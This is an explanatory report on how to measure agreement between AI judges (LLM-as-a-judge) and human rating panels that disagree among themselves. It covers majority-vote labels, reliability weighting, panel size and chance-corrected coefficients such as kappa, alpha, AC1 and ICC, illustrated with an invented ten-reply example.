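# Measuring agreement between AI judges and human panels that disagree among themselves

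## What is compared: the panel's votes and the judge's verdict

An AI judge is a large language model that rates or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. It receives an output, usually with the prompt that led to it and some instructions, and returns a verdict, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", a score from 1 to 5, or the better of two replies. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) lists content moderation, benchmark scoring and automated red-teaming (machine-generated attempts to provoke harmful replies) among its uses. Organizations use AI judges because they can rate far more replies than most organizations could pay people to read.

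That saving is useful only if the judge's verdicts resemble those people would have given. To check this, evaluators first have several people rate each output in a small set, run the judge on the same outputs, and compare the results. If the match is good enough, they use the judge to rate the much larger number of outputs that no person will see.

Close agreement with human ratings on one task is weak evidence of close agreement on another. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models on 20 collections of human ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on a set of instruction-following items and −0.24 on a set of safety ratings. Newer models' rankings also vary by task. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges and ranked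 DeepSeek V3.2 third on MT-Bench, where people chose which of two chatbot replies they preferred, and thirteenth on JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct.

The data from such a check fit in a table. Each row is an item, which consists of one thing to judge and the question about it. Each panelist has a column for their verdicts, and so does the AI judge. The vote distribution for an item is the share of panelists who chose each possible verdict. For example, if three panelists vote "acceptable" and two vote against, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4.

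Real tables of votes often have few raters and many missing ratings. MT-Bench has about 2,400 comparisons, each with zero to five human ratings. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) could study agreement between people on only the 761 comparisons that had at least two ratings. For the other two thirds, nobody knows whether two raters would have agreed.

Raters usually do one of two tasks. They either grade a single reply, with yes or no or on a short scale, or pick the better of two replies, sometimes with a tie allowed. Both are normally forced choices, meaning the rater may pick only one verdict. The same judge can give conflicting results on the two tasks. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of closely matched replies. When the replies were scored separately, those in a pair differed on average by 0.19 points out of 10 for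 one judge and 0.36 for the other, with no significant difference overall, yet both judges still picked winners when comparing the replies directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the same kind of conflict across many models, though less in the leading ones. A panel that compared pairs is therefore a poor check on a judge that will later score replies one at a time.

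The simplest way to record the judge's output is as one verdict per item. An evaluator can also run the judge several times and count how often each verdict comes up, or record a probability for each possible verdict. These probabilities can come directly from the model or from the repeated runs.

### How far a judge agrees with itself

A judge may give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, with 0.8 as the customary threshold for "good". On SummaC, where the judge decides whether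 a summary is consistent with its source article, the models scored 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. On MT-Bench they scored 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of the MT-Bench cases.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's verdicts more consistent across runs, but some still change. Norman and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, report identical verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on a single cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts 0.13 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

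These flips cluster on a minority of items. In a pilot with 50 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of them. On the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. Ayyagari calls these items close calls, but they are identified by the judge's inconsistency, and the experiment does not show whether a human panel would split on them too.

Papers calculate flip rates differently, so comparing them takes some care. Suppose nine runs out of ten return "reply 1" and one returns "reply 2". Yagubyan counts the share of runs outside the most common verdict, which is 10 percent. Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of runs that differ, which is 9 out of 45, or 20 percent. Yagubyan's average of 13.6 percent, from small models at temperature 1 on deliberately close pairs of replies, is therefore further from Ayyagari's figures than it looks.

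An agreement figure from a single run reflects both the judge's general tendency and random variation in that run. Taking the most common verdict of several runs removes some of that variation. On SummaC, it raised Qwen 3's accuracy against the human labels (averaged over the two classes) from 79.4 to 80.6 percent, and Llama 3.1's from 59.1 to 61.4. Haldar and Hockenmaier also report that switching off the randomness lowers accuracy. That claim is less certain, because the drop from an average single run was no larger than one standard deviation between runs for any of the three models.

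A judge can also be consistent without judging well. One that always picked the first reply would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found a milder position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, which scored above 0.95 on repeated runs while clearly favoring one position.

### Why panelists disagree

Researchers have drawn up several overlapping lists of the reasons people disagree. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) attributes disagreement in rating toxic comments to differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear task descriptions and true randomness. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes an earlier scheme by Sandri and colleagues that separates sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Papers also use "ambiguity" differently. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use it for a defect in the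 instructions, while Guerdan and colleagues use it for an item that lacks context and call a loosely defined criterion "vague". Guerdan and colleagues' usage is more convenient for judges, and it leaves four causes to distinguish.

- **Inattention.** A tired panelist goes by keywords and marks a reply as abusive because it quotes an insult, although the reply goes on to condemn it.
- **An ambiguous item.** The user asks "Is it safe to take two?" and the chatbot answers "Yes". Nothing in the transcript names the medicine, and panelists imagine different ones.
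- **A vague criterion.** The instructions ask whether the reply is "helpful". The reply is correct and five times longer than the user wanted, and the instructions are silent on length.
- **Differing values.** The reply contains a mild joke about religion. All the panelists understand it and the question is clear (would you find this offensive?), but two of them would and three would not.

An inattentive vote should be corrected because the panelist would withdraw it on a second look. It carries no information about the reply, so it is not an error for the judge to disagree with it. Harvey and colleagues suggest retraining inattentive raters, giving them feedback or filtering them out. An ambiguous item should be given its missing context or removed from the set. A vague criterion should be reworded. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) likewise treats unclear guidelines as a design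 flaw that clearer instructions can fix, unlike ambiguity in the content itself.

Disagreement caused by differing values is harder to handle. Harvey and colleagues propose a tighter definition, as they do for unclear instructions. That works when the evaluator has a definition to impose, such as a company's written content policy. But when the evaluator wants to know how people react to a joke, the 3–2 split is the correct result, and a rule that forces everyone to the same verdict destroys the information the panel was there to supply.

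The share of disagreement due to each cause varies with the task. For example, the annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments with several questions about each, reviewed the cases where their answers had differed. Before the review, their answers matched exactly on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that differed without conflicting, the figure was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and in those cases the annotators usually accepted each other's readings as valid.

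Few projects do this kind of review. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who tended to treat all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters. This is unfair to the raters and doesn't make ambiguous items any clearer. A cheaper diagnostic is to give the same panelist the same item twice, since a careless vote should tend to change, while a vote based on values should tend to stay the same. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 report such a measurement.

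### An example with ten replies

This report uses an invented example to compare the measures. Five panelists each say whether ten chatbot replies are acceptable, and three AI judges do the same. Each reply's single label is the majority vote, the verdict that most panelists gave. Bold type marks where a judge disagrees with the majority vote.

| Item | Votes for "acceptable" | Votes against | Majority vote | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
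|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | no | no | no | **yes** |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | no | no | no | no |

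The panel is unanimous on items 1, 2, 9 and 10 and split on the other six. Judge A always gives the majority verdict. Judge B makes one mistake, on a reply that all five panelists found acceptable. Judge C departs from the majority three times, each time siding with the minority in a 3–2 split.

The table shows how many panelists dissented but not why, and the reason affects how to interpret judge C's verdict on item 5. Judge C was wrong if the two panelists who voted "no" had not read the reply properly, but if they voted "no" because their values differed, judge C took a side that two of the five also took.

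### Four meanings of agreement

"The judge agrees with the humans" can mean that its verdicts match the panel's majority vote. This comparison is useful to anyone who needs one label per item, such as the operator of a filter that must either show or block each reply. On this measure, judge A scores 10 out of 10, judge B 9 and judge C 7.

Agreement can also mean that the judge agrees with a typical panelist, so that it could take one person's seat on the panel without the results looking any different. The natural measure is the number of individual votes the judge matches. Of the 50 votes in the example, judge A matches 41, judge B 36 and judge C 38. C now ranks above B because B's single mistake went against all five panelists and lost five matches, while each of C's three departures from the majority lost only one, matching two panelists instead of three.

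Agreement with the vote distribution matters to an evaluator who wants to know how contested a reply is, for instance to send doubtful replies to a person or to estimate what share of users would object. A judge that gave "acceptable" a probability of 0.6 for item 5 would match the panel's votes on that item exactly. Judge A matches the majority on every item, but it is of little use for this purpose as long as it returns only "yes" for both items 1 and 5.

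The remaining meaning is agreement with the response set, which contains every verdict that a rater considers reasonable for the item. Under this meaning, the judge is right if careful readers could defend its verdict. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this is the right target wherever the instructions leave room for more than one answer, since the people who use the judge can then decide how to treat a reply that is toxic on one reading and harmless on another. If the panelists considered both answers reasonable on items 5, 6 and 7, judge C made no mistakes. The votes don't show whether they did, because a panelist who found both answers reasonable still had to choose one.

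## Comparing the judge with the majority vote

The usual check on an AI judge reduces the panel's votes on each item to one label, then counts how often the judge's verdict matches it:

agreement = (items where the judge's verdict equals the panel's label) ÷ (all items)

Papers report how often the judge matches the majority vote as accuracy, percent agreement or, in Guerdan and colleagues' work, the hit rate. Many also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance.

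*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), which examines gender bias in stories written by AI models, compares two judge models with the majority vote of four people. The four people answered three questions about each of 100 stories. The judges matched the majority answer between 69 and 86 percent of the time, depending on the model and the question.

Few papers explain how they turned votes into labels. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Among the papers that gave a panel size, the median was three people. Only about 30 percent of the papers described any way of resolving disagreements. Of those, 38 percent took a majority vote, 24 percent averaged the ratings and 17 percent had the raters reach a consensus. About one paper in nine therefore reported using majority voting, though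 the share that used it is probably higher. None of the papers used a power analysis to calculate in advance how many items the study needed to detect a difference of a given size.

### Making one label from many votes

With two options and an odd number of panelists, one option always gets a majority. Even-numbered panels can tie, and often do on contested items. If 60 percent of people would call a reply acceptable, four randomly chosen panelists split 2–2 about 35 percent of the time.

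Evaluators can drop tied items, toss a coin or apply a fixed rule. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), in which panels sorted research pitches into four tiers, excludes ties because coin tosses would add noise. However, the remaining items are easier than the full set. Tossing a coin keeps every item, but no judge can be expected to match more than half of the labels set by coin toss. Fixed rules can be arbitrary. The protocol in *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which pools the verdicts of eleven language models, breaks ties in lexicographic order, so a tie between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would always become "acceptable". A rule based on the intended use is better. For example, the operator of a cautious filter could count every tie as "block".

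With three or more options, the most common verdict may get less than half the votes. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, raters decided whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Some items have five votes but no verdict with more than two. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) notes that MNLI's creators gave these items a dash instead of a label.

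When no verdict has a majority, using the most common one can misrepresent the panel if several options are similar. Suppose two panelists choose "not toxic" and the other three choose "mildly", "moderately" and "severely toxic". The label is "not toxic", although three of the five found the reply toxic. On a numerical scale, the label also depends on how the votes are combined. Votes of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a most common value of 2, a median of 3 and a mean of 3.2.

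Some evaluators keep only items with a clear winner. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement* counts an item as having a single correct label if at least 80 percent of raters chose it, and Mei and colleagues found papers that kept only items with full agreement. This choice can reverse the ranking of judges, as it does for the ten invented replies:

| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
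|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| At least 80 percent of votes | 7 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Unanimous | 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Judge C rises from last place to a perfect score because the stricter rules remove the three items where it disagreed with the majority. An evaluator using either rule could not tell judge C from judge A, and would learn nothing about how either judge handles contested replies.

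A judge can score low even on items where the human labelers agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had two people label 100 chatbot replies to users who had challenged an earlier answer. Where the two agreed, the judge matched them 84 to 96 percent of the time on most questions, but only 44.9 percent of the time on whether the chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Merging those four options into two, keeping the claim or dropping it, raised the figure to 85.2 percent.

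Adjudication keeps the items that raters disagree on and settles them by discussion. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used it to record how 41 papers documented their human ratings. Two people labeled each rating task independently and gave the same answer 79.2 percent of the time. They then discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. Kunilovskaya and colleagues expect the resulting labels to be closer to the truth than independent ones. That is more plausible for questions such as whether a paper states what it paid its raters, where one person can point to a sentence the other missed, than for whether a joke about religion is offensive, where discussion may only reveal who is more willing to give way. Readers often can't tell whether a study used adjudication, since papers that evaluate models report such quality controls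 less often than papers that build datasets.

### Weighting panelists by reliability

A majority vote gives careless and careful panelists equal weight. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each panelist's reliability from the votes alone. It can start by treating the majority labels as correct. It then calculates how often each panelist gives each verdict when the label is "acceptable" and when it is "not acceptable". Using these rates and how common each label is, it estimates how probable each label is for each item given the votes, and revises the labels accordingly. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

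If a panelist is right with probability *a* whichever label is correct, their vote has a weight of log(*a* / (1 − *a*)). A panelist who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time has 0.41, so the first outvotes four of the second. Smaller differences in accuracy often leave the majority label unchanged. Two panelists at 75 percent have a combined weight of 2.20 and lose to three at 70 percent, who have 2.54, but two at 80 percent would win with 2.77. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) derives conditions under which a majority vote gives the same label as the best possible weighting.

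How much the Dawid–Skene method improves on a majority vote depends on the panel. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters labeling items with known answers. With five experts and seven mediocre raters, the method recovered the correct label 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points in a panel that contained two adversarial raters and tended to miss one of the two classes. The method may do less well on real votes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* cites earlier studies in which majority votes did better than more complex models with 10 to 20 fairly accurate raters, because the complex models fitted noise.

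A more basic problem is that the method infers reliability from agreement. A panelist whose values differ from the others' looks unreliable, so their dissent counts for even less than in a simple majority. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that is meant to separate careless raters from groups with genuinely different opinions. The model needs votes from those groups, but small panels often don't include them. If a group makes up 10 percent of the pool, a random panel of three has no one from that group 73 percent of the time, and a panel of five has no one from it 59 percent of the time.

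### The case for the majority label

If every item has one right answer, each panelist finds it 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94 percent of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem and the main reason to prefer a majority label to one person's verdict.

Some evidence fits this account. In the study of research pitches, the junior panel's majority vote was correct on 40.8 percent of pitches. When the researchers drew smaller junior panels, matched in size to the expert panels, the average fell to 36.1 percent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders, first individually and then by majority vote. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average with the majority vote. The increase does not by itself show that the majority was right,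 because it could come either from canceling random errors or from a real difference of opinion in which the models usually shared the more common view.

The theorem also assumes that panelists err independently and that each is right more than half the time. If all five panelists skim a reply and misread it because of the same quoted insult, five votes carry little more information than one. On items that most people get wrong, the majority is less accurate than a single panelist. If five independent panelists are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

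Even when the conditions hold, a narrow majority is weak evidence. Assume again that panelists are right 80 percent of the time, and that either answer was equally likely beforehand. A 5–0 verdict then has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct and a 4–1 verdict 98.5 percent, but a 3–2 verdict only 80 percent. In a 3–2 vote, the two dissenters cancel out two members of the majority, so the label is as reliable as one panelist's opinion. The majority's share of the votes, 60 percent in this case, therefore differs from its chance of being right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) also draws this distinction.

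Given these probabilities, judge B's expected score against the unknown right answers is about 8.35 and judge C's is about 7.55, rather than 9 and 7. B still leads, but more than half of its original two-point lead came from treating the three 3–2 labels as certain.

There is also a sound practical reason to compare the judge with the majority, even when there is no right answer. When a filter needs one decision per reply, a majority vote is a familiar way for a panel to make it. A judge that departs from the majority has then not followed the decision rule, whatever the merits of its verdict. However, this does not make every departure equally serious.

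### Why a 3–2 vote should not count like a 5–0 vote

Suppose now that the panelists on items 5, 6 and 7 all read the reply carefully and disagreed because of their values. The two dissenters on each item made no error, so outvoting them brings the label no closer to a right answer and only records which view was more common on this panel. *Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) calls it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise. That is right for votes like these but too sweeping in general, because some disagreement comes from inattention.

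The agreement score gives a 3–2 label the same weight as a 5–0 label. Judge B scores 0.90 and judge C scores 0.70, even though C matched more of the individual votes. B contradicted a unanimous panel, whereas C disagreed with the majority only on 3–2 items.

An evaluator may still have good reason to prefer B. If a written policy settles the question and the panelists are trained to apply it, a 3–2 vote probably contains two errors, and most of the penalty for C's departures from the majority is justified. The score is 0.70 whether or not these conditions hold, so the evaluator can't use it to determine which situation applies.

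### How unstable small majorities are

Even an evaluator who only wants the majority view of a whole population has a problem, because a small panel often fails to find it. Suppose that 60 percent of people would call a reply acceptable, and five of them, chosen at random, vote on it. The panel returns "acceptable" if three, four or five members vote that way. Three particular panelists vote "acceptable" and the other two vote against with probability 0.6³ × 0.4², and there are 10 ways to choose the three. The same reasoning for four and five votes gives:

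10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The panel therefore returns the population's majority view only about 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single person. In general, for an odd number *n* of panelists and a share *p* of the population holding the majority view, this probability is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* above *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

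| Panelists | 60 percent hold the view | 70 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| 11 | 75% | 92% | 99% |
| 25 | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Most benchmarks use panels of three to five people, according to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026). Panels of this size work well when opinion is lopsided. But if the population they are drawn from is split 60–40, a panel needs 41 members to have a 90 percent chance that its majority matches the population's. A panel of three has a 65 percent chance, and adding a fourth member doesn't change this if a coin toss settles ties.

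A small panel's majority vote can differ from the population's, which limits how well any judge can score. When the population splits 60–40 on a reply, a judge that always gave the population's majority view would match a five-person panel's majority vote only 68 percent of the time. Two separate panels of five would give the same label 57 percent of the time.

Rankings of judges are unstable for the same reason. If one panelist had voted the other way on item 5, that label would have flipped and judges B and C would have tied at 8 out of 10. Another flipped vote, on item 6 or 7, would have put C ahead, so two votes out of 50 decide which judge looks better. Suppose opinion on items 5, 6 and 7 divides 60–40 in the direction the panel voted, and a new panel of five votes on them while the other seven labels stay fixed. B would keep its lead 32 percent of the time, the judges would tie 44 percent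 of the time, and C would lead the remaining 24 percent. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proves a related result for AI systems scored against human majority labels: if a single vote decides even one label, removing panelists at random can change the ranking when scores are close.

Votes on real items confirm that narrow majorities often change when more people vote. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new votes on each of 1,599 items from MNLI and 1,514 from SNLI, a similar collection. Exactly three of the five original raters had agreed on each item. With the new votes, the most common verdict changed on 32 percent of the MNLI items and 25 percent of the SNLI items.

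Chance may not explain all of these changes, since Nie and colleagues used new raters and screened them strictly. One SNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and asks whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters said it did, but 93 of the 100 new raters chose "neutral". If only 7 percent of people hold the original view, it would win a majority on a random panel of five about three times in a thousand. That could happen by chance in a collection of 10,000 items, but the two groups may also have read the instructions differently, and a larger panel would not correct for that difference.

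## Correcting for agreement by chance

Two raters can agree often without reading anything. If each calls 90 percent of replies acceptable and picks them at random, their verdicts match on 82 percent of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected coefficients subtract this kind of agreement and express the rest as a share of the room above it:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

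A negative value means the raters agreed less often than would be expected by chance. The common coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

### Four estimates of chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares two raters and estimates chance agreement from each rater's own verdict rates. If one says "acceptable" at rate *p*₁ and the other at rate *p*₂, chance agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). In the ten-reply example, the majority vote is "acceptable" on six items, and judges B and C each say "acceptable" on five. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5 for both judges. Judge B's raw agreement of 0.90 becomes a kappa of 0.80, and judge C's 0.70 becomes 0.40.

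Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a whole panel. Observed agreement is the share of pairs of panelists who give the same verdict, averaged over items. All ten pairs agree on a 5–0 item, six on a 4–1 item and four on a 3–2 item, so human–human agreement in the example is 0.70. Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled votes. Of the 50 votes, 27 are "acceptable", so chance agreement is 0.54² + 0.46² = 0.503. The coefficient is (0.70 − 0.503) ÷ (1 − 0.503), or about 0.40.

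Krippendorff's alpha also pools the votes, but its chance term is the probability that two votes drawn from the pool without replacement match. After one "acceptable" vote is drawn, only 26 remain, so chance agreement is (27 × 26 + 23 × 22) ÷ (50 × 49) = 0.493 and alpha is about 0.41. The gap between alpha and Fleiss' kappa shrinks as the number of votes grows. Alpha has the practical advantage of handling missing votes and ordered scales.

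Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, defines chance agreement differently. He assumes that raters guess on only some items, and counts agreement as due to chance only when at least one of them guesses. He approximates the frequency of guessing by 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of "acceptable" votes. This is 1 when the votes divide evenly and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. With two options, a guess produces a match half the time, so the chance agreement in his coefficient, AC1, is half of this, or 2*p*(1 − *p*). For the example panel, chance agreement is 0.497 and AC1 is 0.40.

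The coefficients for the panel are nearly the same because the two verdicts are almost equally common. Even so, a small difference can change how a paper labels the agreement. In Landis and Koch's 1977 scheme, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". The same 50 votes are "fair" by Fleiss' kappa and "moderate" by Krippendorff's alpha. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary.

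Fixed thresholds are a poor fit for subjective tasks. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) reports that journals typically expect a coefficient of at least 0.6, while coefficients range from 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity ratings and are typically between 0.3 and 0.5 for user preferences. Rejecting everything below 0.6 would exclude most data of this kind, however carefully people had rated it.

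When raters choose between two replies, kappa depends on how the categories are defined. In *PriorProof* (2026), three raters chose between two mathematical proofs in each of 76 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.519 with two categories, one for each side of a pair. Treating each proof as a separate category would have made chance agreement tiny. If no proof appeared in more than one pair, kappa would have risen to about 0.76 for the same choices.

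### When one verdict is much more common

When most of a chatbot's replies are acceptable, kappa can look surprisingly low. The table gives three invented results for a judge and a majority vote on 100 replies.

| Case | Both "acceptable" | Only the judge "acceptable" | Only the majority "acceptable" | Both "not acceptable" | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
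| Balanced set | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Lopsided set | 91 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Lopsided set, judge accepts everything | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

In each of the first two cases, the judge matches the majority 92 times out of 100. Chance agreement is 0.5 in the balanced set but 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 in the lopsided one. In the lopsided set, the judge therefore beats chance by only 0.015 out of a possible 0.095, which gives a kappa of about 0.16. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox.

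Gwet attributes the low value to a faulty estimate of chance agreement. In one of his examples, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 0.944, but Scott's pi, the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03. He argues that these raters should count as highly reliable.

His argument is easier to follow if we assume that the judge and the majority are each right 95.8 percent of the time, whatever the correct answer, and err independently. On average, they would then produce the balanced table if half the replies were unacceptable and the lopsided one if only 0.9 percent were. Their accuracy is the same in both tables, yet kappa falls from 0.84 in the balanced table to 0.16 in the lopsided one, while AC1 rises slightly.

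The low kappa is still informative. Under the same assumptions, only about one in six of the judge's rejections in the lopsided set would be correct, because the judge would wrongly reject more acceptable replies than there are replies that deserve rejection. The third row shows a more serious problem with AC1. A judge that accepts everything scores 0.95, higher than the judge that caught one of the five replies the majority rejected. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 0.5 when there are two options. It approaches zero as one verdict becomes nearly universal, which makes AC1 almost the same as raw agreement.

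An operator who wants the judge to catch rare harmful replies should therefore prefer kappa to AC1, and should look first at the share of harmful replies that the judge catches. Someone who only wants to know how often the judge gives the same label as the majority can use the raw agreement of 0.92. AC1 is more useful for comparing the reliability of raters across sets with different shares of acceptable replies, but only if the raters are about equally accurate on acceptable and harmful replies, which is doubtful for a judge that tends to approve any reply.

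Whichever coefficient they choose, evaluators should publish the four counts so that readers can calculate the others. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values, so evaluators should also avoid applying the Landis–Koch labels to AC1. In the lopsided set, switching from kappa to AC1 would change the label from "slight" to "almost perfect".

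### Scores on an ordered scale

If a panelist gives a reply 5 out of 5, plain kappa treats a judge's score of 4 as just as much of a miss as a score of 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit based on the distance between the scores. On a scale with *K* points, two scores *d* points apart earn 1 − *d*/(*K* − 1) with linear weights, or 1 − (*d*/(*K* − 1))² with quadratic weights. A one-point difference on a five-point scale therefore earns 0.75 with linear weights and about 0.94 with quadratic weights. The evaluator calculates both observed and chance agreement from these credits and puts them into the usual formula. Krippendorff's alpha has an ordinal version that also weights disagreements by distance.

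Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but it still has the prevalence problem. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal issues from court decisions, reports scores for the form of 28 summaries. The scores matched exactly 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the scores fell in one category.

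For numerical scores, many researchers use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It separates the variation in scores into differences between items, differences between raters' average scores, and a remainder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the version for absolute agreement. With *n* items and *k* raters, the coefficient for a single rater is:

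ICC = (MS_I − MS_E) ÷ (MS_I + (*k* − 1) × MS_E + (*k*/*n*) × (MS_R − MS_E))

MS_I, MS_R and MS_E are the mean squares (sums of squared differences divided by their degrees of freedom) for items, raters and the remainder. The MS_R term lowers the coefficient when one rater consistently scores higher than another.

Correlations have no term for chance agreement, and they don't penalize a judge for being consistently lenient. Suppose a panel scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is 1, and so are Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, which use only the order of the replies. The ICC is 0.77, and unweighted kappa is −0.23 because the judge never gives the same score as the panel. If the evaluator only wants to know which reply is best, the leniency is harmless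 and correlation is the right measure. But the leniency matters if replies need a score of 4 to pass, because the judge would pass two replies and the panel only one.

Rank correlations also have difficulty with short scales, which produce many ties. When a rater scores 100 replies from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Correlation* that researchers disagree about how well rank correlations handle ties.

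An ICC for a panel's average can also make its members seem to agree more than they do. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. On every scale, each group's averages were highly reliable. Agreement between the two groups' averages was lower; it was best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. An average of 12 people's scores can be highly reliable even if they often disagree. For example, if the ICC for one rater is 0.40, the ICC for the mean of 12 is 0.89.

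### Whether a judge belongs in these formulas

Statisticians developed these coefficients to check whether people could apply the same instructions consistently. Krippendorff set three conditions for interpreting alpha as reliability: the raters work independently from the same instructions, they are interchangeable, and nobody knows the correct answers. Elangovan and colleagues object that a judge and a panelist are not interchangeable, because the panelists' verdicts are the standard for evaluating the judge.

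They also object that chance correction is designed for random errors, while a machine's errors are usually systematic. A panelist's careless vote may change on a second look, but a judge that rates replies higher for being long will do so on every long reply. In one of their tests, Claude 3 Sonnet labeled about 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI 20 times each. Krippendorff's alpha between its runs was 0.96, but alpha between its most common answer and the human majority was only 0.72. Most of its disagreement with the human majority must therefore come from something other than random variation between runs.

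Pooling the judge with the panel can hide such errors. In the ten-reply example, adding judge B as a sixth panelist raises alpha from 0.41 to 0.42, even though B rejected a reply that all five people accepted. B agreed with the majority on the other nine replies, which more than offsets that error.

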